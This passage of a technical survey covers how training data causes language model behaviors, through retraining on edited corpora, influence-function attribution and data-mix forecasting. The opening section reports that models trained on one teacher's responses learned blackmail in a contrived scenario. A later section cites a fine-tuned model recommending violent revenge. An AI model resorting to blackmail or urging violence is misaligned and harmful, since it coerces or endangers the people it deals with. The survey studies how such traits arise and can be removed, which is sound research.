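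To separate these explanations, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on responses from different teachers. It then tested for date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, and for blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both appeared when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original responses, which came from other models. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused the difference.

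The team then looked for the responses that caused each trait. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts where either teacher's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced the trait, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses for the rest, the trait stayed almost as strong. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to roleplay.

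This may be because new responses show the model what to do instead, while after deletion the model can still learn from related behavior. Google DeepMind could not tell whether the trait came back through milder examples or through a broader persona. Either way, someone counting date mentions would have correctly identified the most influential prompts but wrongly predicted the effect of removing them.

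Subliminal learning is a less likely explanation because the teacher and student started from different weights. Students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

The results also suggest recording a simple statistic, the share of responses that come from each source. When the team mixed responses from the two sources at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was less predictable and took fewer Gemini responses to increase. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data, was enough.

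A third trait behaved differently. Gemini 3 Flash tends to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. This tendency decreased when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The team has not determined whether Gemini's prompts or the responses to them cause the trait, so it is still unclear which a developer should change.

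## Testing a forecast by retraining on an altered corpus

Google DeepMind could only find out which Gemini responses caused date confusion by changing them and retraining. Forecasts based on counts need the same kind of test, because frequent things also differ from rare ones in other ways. Paris, for example, is an old city that often appears alongside other famous names, which may help a model recall facts about it regardless of how often it is mentioned.

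### Estimating causes without retraining

Retraining is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causes from finished models. They drew a graph of everything they thought could affect a model's answer, with arrows from causes to effects. The graph identifies the variables Z that could distort the link between a corpus statistic X and the answer Y. One can then compare cases with the same Z and average the results:

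P(Y if we set X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

Suppose that for famous people, 60% of a model's answers name the place most often mentioned with them and 20% name the runner-up. For obscure people, the figures are 30% and 20%. If a quarter of the people are famous, the adjusted effect is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 percentage points.

The main model in the study was BERT, an older design that fills in hidden words. The standard version favored the answer that co-occurs most with the subject by 18.5 points. It favored the answer that co-occurs most with the wording of the question, whatever the subject, by 12.4 points, and having seen the exact sentence had an effect of only 3 points. The study also used prompts such as "Paris is not the capital of" to test whether the model was ignoring the wording.

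These estimates are causal only if the graph includes every common cause, which cannot be confirmed from the data. The term that co-occurs most often is also often the right answer, so part of the 18.5 points may come from the model having learned the fact.

### Repeating one stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues test causes directly by repeating a short stretch of training on edited text. They select test items that the model learned during that stretch. A fact counts as learned if the model first gets it right at the end of the stretch and keeps getting it right at later checkpoints, up to step 10,000 for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and step 30,000 for the 7-billion-weight model.

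Next they find the documents in the stretch that match those items and replace these documents with unrelated ones from the following stretch, nearly always of exactly the same length. They then reload the earlier checkpoint, including the optimizer's state (its record of recent weight changes), and resume training. They keep the learning rate and the order of the other documents the same.

Finally, they compare the result with several reruns on the unaltered text. These are needed because even identical reruns gave different results, which the researchers attribute to splitting the work across GPUs. They selected only items that the original model had answered correctly, and on three multiple-choice tests, the unaltered reruns averaged between 78% and 90% on those items. Comparing the edited runs with the original model would therefore have shown a drop of 10 to 22 points even if the edits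 had no effect.

For simple facts, such as the capital of Greece, the researchers altered two stretches of the corpus for each model and ran every version five times. Removing the documents that mentioned both entities in a selected fact meant replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Removing every document that mentioned either entity lowered accuracy to the baseline but meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of documents. Accuracy on the other facts, which served as controls, barely changed.

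The documents therefore helped the models learn these particular facts. The edits covered only the last 500 of 2,000 or 3,000 training steps for the smaller model, and the last 150 of 2,150 or 3,150 for the larger one. At least three-quarters of those steps used unaltered data, which probably contained many of the same pairs, so the accuracy that remained after the smaller edit doesn't show that co-occurrence explains only part of learning. The larger edit is also hard to interpret, because it removed the model's recent exposure to the names as well as to the facts.

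Two further tests support the role of co-occurrence. Moving matching documents earlier in training made the models learn more of the facts early, but not all of them. Replacing the matching documents with others about the same type of fact but different entities lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with unrelated documents. Text about similar facts therefore did not make up for losing text about the specific pair.

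### Swapping pronouns

Nadkarni and colleagues measured gender bias with WinoBias, a set of paired sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The task is to identify which person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession minus its accuracy when it doesn't. The researchers selected pairs that the model got right only in the stereotyped version. They then changed the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender in documents that mentioned the relevant professions.

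The swap reduced bias in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. It changed at most 0.7% of tokens, spread over 4.5% to 12.1% of documents. Since the rest of each document stayed the same, the change in pronouns very likely caused the reductions, but their sizes are uncertain. For the larger model, only 18 pairs involving professions stereotyped as female qualified, so a single pair can change the result by almost 6 percentage points.

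Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found that changing pronouns in the last part of the pretraining data could reduce a model's gender bias. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of pretraining, about 21 or 63 billion tokens, with most masculine pronouns made feminine. The result applies to a finished base model, but it doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted through further training on ordinary text.

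### Questions without a convenient pair of names

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used two retrieval methods to find 1,000 documents per question. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, and DPR compares vectors that a trained model computes. The table gives average accuracy on the selected questions over three runs.

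| Test | Model size | Unaltered text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
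| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Replacing the BM25 matches always did more damage. One reason may be that BM25 finds more relevant documents, according to GPT-5's labels on a sample of the matches. But the BM25 matches were also longer, so replacing them changed 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text. A run that replaced the same amount of randomly chosen text would help separate the two explanations.

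Neither method was precise. GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% of the sampled documents as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the method.

### Setting word frequencies by hand

Researchers can also control how often words appear in the training data, as Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) did in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They studied how BERT selects singular or plural verb forms, such as "adds" and "add". In ordinary text, BERT made fewer mistakes on frequent forms. But frequent forms also tend to be more common than the other form of the same verb, so it was unclear whether the form's own count or the ratio between the two counts explained the difference.

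Researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from Wikipedia, then put back a chosen number of them and trained new models from scratch. For nine models, the training data contained the singular and plural of each verb equally often, from once each to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. For other models, the researchers held one form at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more common.

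Both the count and the ratio therefore affect BERT's choice of verb form, and a forecast that uses only the count of the right answer will miss the effect of the wrong answer's frequency. The two effects also seem to work differently. BERT often failed to learn whether a verb form was singular or plural if it had seen few examples of that form. When the competing form was common, BERT's internal activity still distinguished singular from plural, but the model tended to choose the more common form anyway.

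This design isolates frequency much better than deleting documents about a topic, because the training sets differed in size by less than 1% and the 60 verbs were the same throughout. But it requires training a new model for every setting, which is practical for BERT and far too expensive for a large current model.

### Removing names throughout training

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, made a much broader edit. They used software to find names in the training text and replaced them with placeholders such as PERSON184, keeping the same placeholder for repeated mentions within a document. The software missed about 13% of names. The table shows the effect on recall, averaged over two tests, for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

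| Training text | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.1% |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 20.9% |
| Three-quarters replaced | 9.0% |
| All replaced | 2.9% |
| Random tokens masked at the same rate as names | 28.7% |
| Ordinary text first, then text with all detected names replaced | 28.5% |

The random-masking control lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so most of the fall to 2.9% came from losing names in particular. Accuracy was also 2.9% when the test questions kept their real names, so the placeholders in the questions did not cause the fall. Still, a model that has rarely seen names may be bad at writing them, which would lower its score even on facts it had partly learned.

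These results also roughly test forecasts based on counts. If the software replaces half of all names independently, about a quarter of the sentences that link two names keep both; if it replaces three-quarters, about a sixteenth do. Starting from 34.1%, the logistic curve fitted earlier to the BLOOM results would predict accuracies of about 28% and 24%. The actual accuracies were 20.9% and 9.0%, much lower than the curve predicts. The comparison is loose, because the models and tests differ and the edit also removed mentions of each name on its own. But it shows why a curve fitted to natural differences in frequency may not predict the effect of an edit.

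### Choosing the edit, the timing and the number of runs

Changing a few tokens preserves a document's topic and style, so it is easier to tell what caused any change in the model, but the edit may be too small to have a measurable effect. Replacing whole documents has a larger effect but also removes everything else they contain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies a useful control to fine-tuning data, making the same change to the selected examples and to matched random ones. If both have the same effect, the selection method has added nothing.

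The experiment also needs to control the order of the training data. Nadkarni and colleagues kept the order the same except where they replaced documents. Sindlinger and colleagues gave their full and filtered models the same initial weights but shuffled each model's training data separately, so some of the difference between a full and a filtered model may come from the order.

The best time to make the edit depends on the question. To learn how a model first acquires a fact, it makes sense to alter the text just before the model learns it. Testing whether a model needs certain text requires an edit that covers all of training, as when Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and retrained from the start. Late edits don't necessarily undo what a model has already learned. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, training on ordinary text and then on anonymized text left recall at 28.5%, close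 to the result for random masking, although a longer second stage might have erased more.

The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. If the two sets of n runs have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√[(s₁² + s₂²)/n].

On SciQ, replacing the BM25 matches lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 41.5 points. The standard deviation across three runs was 1.4 points with unaltered text and 2.3 with the matches replaced, so the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, and the drop is far too large to be noise. On MMLU, replacing the DPR matches lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is weak evidence of an effect with so few runs.

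Repeated runs from one checkpoint also understate the uncertainty, because they share their earlier training and data order. A model trained from another random seed might have learned different facts during that earlier training, or depended less on the same documents. Testing whether a result generalizes requires several seeds as well as several reruns.

### What a short run can't show about a finished model

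A resumed run stops soon after the edit, when the edit's effect may be close to its largest. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured what happens over the rest of training. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, some models received a short passage about a real person, some a short passage about an invented person, some random characters, and the rest no insertion. Models with the same seed were identical until that step, and the training software was fully deterministic, so the insertion caused every later difference between them.

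Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other one. This was true for both passages and all eight seeds. The loss was lower by 0.039 on the passage about the invented person and by 0.044 on the one about the real person, so the models gave each token about 4% more probability on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference for either passage.

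The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the invented person, because the final test could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.025. For the real person, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.079, so it might have missed an effect as large as the original one. The experiment also tested only one exposure, early in the training of a small model, so it provides little evidence about a fact that keeps reappearing.

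The facts that Nadkarni and colleagues suppressed could also return if they appeared again in later training text. Their experiments show that certain documents affected when the models learned these facts, but not whether the models would have lacked them at the end of training.

A short early run can also miss effects that appear later in training. In the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of relevant terms only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through pretraining. The correlation was largely absent from smaller models. A researcher whose resumed run ended before that point, or used a smaller model, could have wrongly concluded that frequency didn't matter.

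## Tracing a behavior back to documents with influence scores

Retraining can show what a set of documents contributed, but researchers have to choose the set first. To find candidates, they can use influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how removing each document would change it. These estimates can rank every document in a corpus by how much it supported a particular answer, including documents that a word search would miss.

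### From removing a document to a formula

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the query, which is the answer under study, and let g be the gradient of the loss on one training document.

Suppose training has reached the lowest possible average loss over n documents. At that point the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Removing one document takes away its share of the total, g/n, so the weights must move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a small move is enough. If the matrix H holds the curvature for every pair of weights, the move is H⁻¹g/n, and multiplying it by the query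 gradient gives the effect on the answer:

rise in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Researchers usually drop 1/n, which is the same for every document, and call the rest the influence score. A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

A model with two weights shows why curvature matters. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 2), document A's gradient is (3, 1) and document B's is (0, 3). Without curvature, A scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and B scores 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. Then suppose the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 4 for the second, with no interaction between them. Dividing each product by the matching curvature gives 3/2 + 2/4 = 2.0 for A and 0/2 + 6/4 = 1.5 for B, so A now ranks above B. B affects the answer only through the second weight, and moving that weight raises the loss on the other documents more steeply. In a corpus of a million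 documents, removing A would raise the query's loss by about two millionths.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a curvature matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store or invert. The alternative that needs the least compute is gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature and compares only the gradients, as in the scores of 5 and 6.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues developed a more careful method, TrackStar, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across documents and queries. This gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as the wording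 of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length. The stored gradients for the 365 million passages of the C4 corpus take up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for new queries.

The scaling keeps long or unusual documents from dominating the ranking, but the score then shows how well a document's gradient lines up with the query's, not how much the answer would change without the document. In the two-weight example, scaling after the curvature correction gives A a score of 0.75 and B 0.82, so B comes first again.

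EK-FAC approximates the curvature more closely. It treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces one matrix of 256 trillion entries with two of 16 million each. A simpler version, K-FAC, skips a final correction that requires another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction barely changed the rankings.

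### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires that the model be at the exact minimum of its training loss and that the loss curve upward in every direction. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and some directions are flat or curve downward, so H may have no usable inverse. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes the inverse usable but changes the quantity the score estimates.

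The effect of removing one document varies with randomness in training, so it may have no single true value. Even a perfect estimate of that effect can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a group of documents. If ten pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, but the model may not learn the fact if all ten are removed.

Some newer methods follow training step by step, so they don't need it to have reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates by leaving single examples out of single training steps and continuing the run. The existing formulas assumed that each step is proportional to the gradient, but most developers use the AdamW optimizer, which also uses past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. For a GPT-2 model training further on Wikipedia text at the lowest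 learning rate, a formula that accounted for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned at the highest rate they tried, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. Pretraining uses a fairly high learning rate and runs for a very large number of steps, so scores for documents seen early in pretraining are probably among the least reliable.

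### Documents that teach a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to study two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Ranking an entire corpus for one query would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for 80 queries per model. Half of the queries were factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest. The other half asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or the solution of a linear equation.

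A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on the others well, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents and found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found a full answer only twice for the smaller model, by combining documents, and never for the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions it contained at least one step of the solution in a document outside the top 500.

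The top documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For every slope question given to the larger model, at least one of the top 100 documents explained the method in mathematics or code.

This suggests that a forecaster should count documents that show how to solve a problem rather than documents that contain the answer, but only for skills a model learns well. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-J's multiplication, which depended heavily on how common the numbers were, would not have qualified. More code also might not improve a model's mathematics, because code was overrepresented among both the documents that most helped the answers and those that most hurt them.

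The small sample is another weakness, because it would probably have missed the relevant documents if the models had relied on a few rare ones for each calculation. Ruis and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have done this for such simple arithmetic, and the consistent scores across questions support that view. They tested the method by removing influential documents from fine-tuning data, which lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but they did not repeat pretraining without the documents that explain slopes.

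### Documents that state a fact

It seems natural to expect that the most influential documents for a fact are the ones that state it. Chang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on C4. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked all 365 million passages with TrackStar and with BM25, the standard keyword search method.

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. At least one appeared in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The average of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, which would be 1 if that passage always came first, was 0.687 for BM25 and 0.338 for TrackStar.

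TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that change the model's answer. The researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten passages raised that probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

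Many of the influential passages could help the model make a good guess at the answer. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage included his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other passages only repeated the answer. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated the notice "this entry is only available in English". Some were probably noise, such as a podcast about comics that ranked highly for the city where Cadillac was founded.

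The extra training step measures how much the finished model would learn from a passage, which may differ from how much the passage helped it learn the fact originally. The model has little left to learn from a passage stating a fact it already knows well. This may be one reason TrackStar's top passages stated the fact less often for the most frequent facts, those with at least 10,000 matching passages, than for moderately frequent ones. In general, though, the top passages stated the fact more often for models that were larger or trained for longer. Co-occurrence counts may therefore be a better guide to what larger models learn from than these results suggest.

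Running a word search first and calculating gradients only for the matches would save compute, but it could discard many of the documents that a gradient method would rank highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring examples on 35 fine-tuned models and found that gradient methods agreed little with methods based on shared words or similar meaning.

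### Checking the scores against deleted text

These studies lacked a known right answer, because nobody had shown which documents taught each model what it knew. Sindlinger and colleagues supplied one by deleting grammatical constructions from a corpus, and they did the same with facts. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the model trained without the deleted text got wrong. For these items, they checked whether they could identify the deleted sentences from the full model's influence scores.

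Each grammar test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that came from the deleted text, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Construction | Test items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
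|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, but more elaborate methods were not always better, since TrackStar did worse than plain gradient similarity on questions. BM25 found deleted sentences 100% of the time for "himself" and similar words, which is unsurprising because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and the researchers had used the pronouns to decide what to delete. BM25 matched K-FAC on questions and did worse than K-FAC on the other two constructions.

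Some of the apparent misses are probably correct. The filter for questions found only 62% of the real cases in a hand-checked sample, so a high-ranking sentence could contain the construction and still count as an error. Many other misses were related to the construction. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also shows that a pronoun should match "boy".

More worryingly, with questions and reflexive pronouns, the scores found nearly as many deleted sentences for items that did not depend on them as for items that did. High scores in these cases may partly reflect how similar the sentences are, whether or not the model depended on them.

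For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities when the model had trained on a general corpus, and 26% when it had trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. Random choice would find such a sentence less than 1% of the time, so the scores are informative. They may be better than these percentages suggest, because sentences that named only one of the entities did not count as hits, even though the researchers had also deleted these sentences if the entity was not too common. In the Wikipedia model, most of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one entity. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because scaling gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

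The evaluation used small models and relied on having both a correct and an incorrect version of each answer. With only the correct version, the scores worked about as well for facts and two of the constructions but poorly for "anymore" and "himself". A developer investigating an unexpected behavior may not know what alternative to compare it with.

### Searching for a concept

A query can also contain details unrelated to the behavior of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about subjects like legal terms and tax relief.

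Their method replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction v in the model's internal activity, such as one that becomes more active when the model gives "evil" answers. With this method, the influential examples for the revenge answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. This reduced the unwanted trait in every case, and the concept method did better than ordinary influence functions. A model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset scored only about 1 out of 100 for "evil", while one trained on just the top-ranked examples of insecure code scored about ten times as high.

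The researchers also derived two cheaper scores by dropping the curvature and some of the other terms. If a is the model's internal activity on a training example, the scores are

quick score = v · a

difference score = v · (a − activity on the model's own answer).

The difference score measures what an example would add to the model's existing behavior. For 1,000 examples, the quick score took 57 seconds, the difference score 142 and influence functions 1,161. Neither of the two faster scores needs a fine-tuned model, so a developer can use them to forecast a dataset's effect before training on it.

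On real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of examples that the quick score rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the examples, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the quick score sometimes failed when the flawed examples were only distantly related to the behavior being tested, as with mistakes in school mathematics. Kowal and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, where the starting model already represents the concept, whereas pretraining starts from a model that doesn't.

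### From tracing to action

An obvious use of influence scores is to delete the documents that rank highest for an unwanted behavior. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language. They trained a 160-million-weight Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the training examples by their average influence on toxic continuations, and retrained the model from scratch without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the examples cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 21%.

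A much simpler filter did better. Replacing the examples that a classifier rated as toxic cut the same model's average toxicity score by 39% without raising perplexity. This filter had an advantage because the same classifier graded the outputs, but the comparison still counts against deletion based on influence.

Coalson and colleagues subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations because common words such as "the" contributed to high scores. They also scored every token separately, since a single score for a long document could hide one toxic sentence. They then gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens and flagged 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbors of the worst ones.

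They also stopped deleting text. Their method, IF-Guide, leaves the flagged tokens in place but trains the model to give them a low probability:

loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(flagged tokens).

The second term gets smaller as the flagged tokens become less likely. Training this way made toxicity 4 to 10 times lower than it was with ordinary training, depending on the model and the measure. The table gives results for a model with a billion weights. The second column is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the last column is accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

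| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Banned words filtered | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxic examples filtered | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide is clearly the most effective at reducing toxicity, but it also does the most damage to general language ability. It did much less damage when used during further training of a finished model. With up to 800 million additional tokens, average toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 5 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

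IF-Guide differed from the filters in these comparisons both in how it chose text and in how training used that text. The filters only removed the text, while IF-Guide penalized it during training. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the penalty, and a classifier that needs little compute might have done as well if it had flagged tokens for the same penalty.

### From one model to the next

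An influence score needs a trained model because both gradients depend on the weights. Before training, the weights are random, so a document's gradient shows only how to improve a model that can't yet predict text well. This rules out using a model's own influence scores to forecast what it will learn, but scores from another model may help.

A small model can score the corpus for a large one. When Coalson and colleagues used different models to choose the flagged tokens, the average toxicity score of the resulting model changed by at most 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tokens flagged using the 160-million-weight model often worked about as well as those flagged using larger ones. That model scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 1.4 million for a full training run of the largest Olmo 3 model.

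Another option is to work out what the influential documents have in common and look for it in the next corpus. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but a developer can check any corpus for a property such as "shows each step of a calculation". Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. They propose a loop in which researchers trace a behavior, guess which property of the documents matters, test the guess in a small training run, and turn it into a rule for selecting data.

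The test is necessary because documents that influenced a model earlier in training may not help it later. Simple sums might teach a model to add and then become redundant, while algebra might be useless until the model can add. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a change to the data relative to a particular checkpoint, data mix and remaining training budget. A high influence score shows that a document probably contributed, but not that more documents like it would help. Even a successful change to the data would not prove that the explanation behind it was right.

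In IF-Guide, Coalson and colleagues found that dense clusters of high-scoring tokens mattered more than whole documents, and they showed that acting on this worked in models of several sizes. But they always flagged tokens in the same sample of web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether such clusters would identify harmful text in a new corpus. The structural patterns that Dai and colleagues found in indirect evidence for grammar also still need to be tested on a new corpus.

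Matlin and colleagues also describe an experiment that could refute their position. Researchers would derive selection rules from influence scores, apply them to a corpus not used to discover them, and compare the results with those of methods that need less compute, such as quality classifiers or an existing model's perplexity on each document. Each method would get the same total compute, including any used to discover the rules, so the competing methods could use the compute they saved for more training or for trying other data mixes. The position would be refuted if the influence-based rules did not perform better than the other methods.

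Matlin and colleagues have not run this comparison. It is a demanding standard, especially if a rule has to save as much compute on a single new corpus as it took to discover. A rule that works on many corpora could lose the first comparison and still save compute over several generations of models, so the test would be fairer if it divided the compute spent on discovery among all the runs that use the rule.

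## Carrying a forecast from small trial runs to a full-size model

Influence scores help explain a model that someone has already trained. To choose data for a new model, developers usually train many small models on different mixes of text, measure how the results depend on the mix, and use the most promising mix for the full-size model. This method requires no theory of which documents matter, but it works only if small and large models benefit from the same data.

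### Predicting a score from a mix

The developer first divides the corpus into buckets, such as code, forum posts and scientific papers, then gives each small model different shares of them. A regression relates those shares to the models' scores. In its simplest form,

predicted score = c + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₖsₖ,

where s is a bucket's share of the mix and b measures how strongly the score depends on that share. If b is 30 points for code and 10 for forum posts, moving 5% of the mix from forum posts to code should raise the score by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

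Under this formula, the best mix is always 100% text from the bucket with the largest b. In practice, adding more of the same kind of text helps less and less, so the regression has to fit a curve. Data mixing laws, an early version of the method, use a curved formula to predict loss from the shares. Researchers then combine that formula with scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size and training length, to forecast a larger run.

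RegMix, a method from 2025, assumes that the best data mix for tiny models is also the best for a large one. As finisky explains in a blog post, it trains 512 models of a million weights on a billion tokens each. It draws the mixes at random around each source's share of the available text, so a source with 1% of the tokens is unlikely to get half the mix. Using decision trees instead of linear regression to predict loss from the mix raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses from 0.90 to 0.98. But this test used models of the same tiny size as those in the fit, so it doesn't show that the ranking holds for much larger ones.

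*Data Mixture Optimization* makes the uncertainty about scale explicit. It chooses the data mix, model size and training length of each trial run by weighing the compute the run needs against what it is likely to reveal about the full-size model. The simulator for testing such strategies uses data from 472 pretraining runs.

Mixing seems to help. Ai2 reports that a mix chosen with its Olmix tool did 12% better on downstream tasks than no mixing, and was three times as data-efficient. But no mixing is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a mix chosen by an experienced developer would be more informative.

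### Marin's thousand trial runs

Marin, an open project at the nonprofit Open Athena, used this method for a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. The model finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team chose the data.

The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then another 13.66 billion tokens of documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The second step matters for forecasting because leaked answers would make the data containing them look more useful than it is. Software then sorted the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics.

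The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes of these buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each bucket's share of the mix. A thousand runs is about five per bucket, which may be enough to estimate roughly how much each one helps. But there are 19,900 pairs of buckets, so the runs contain little information about which pairs work well together.

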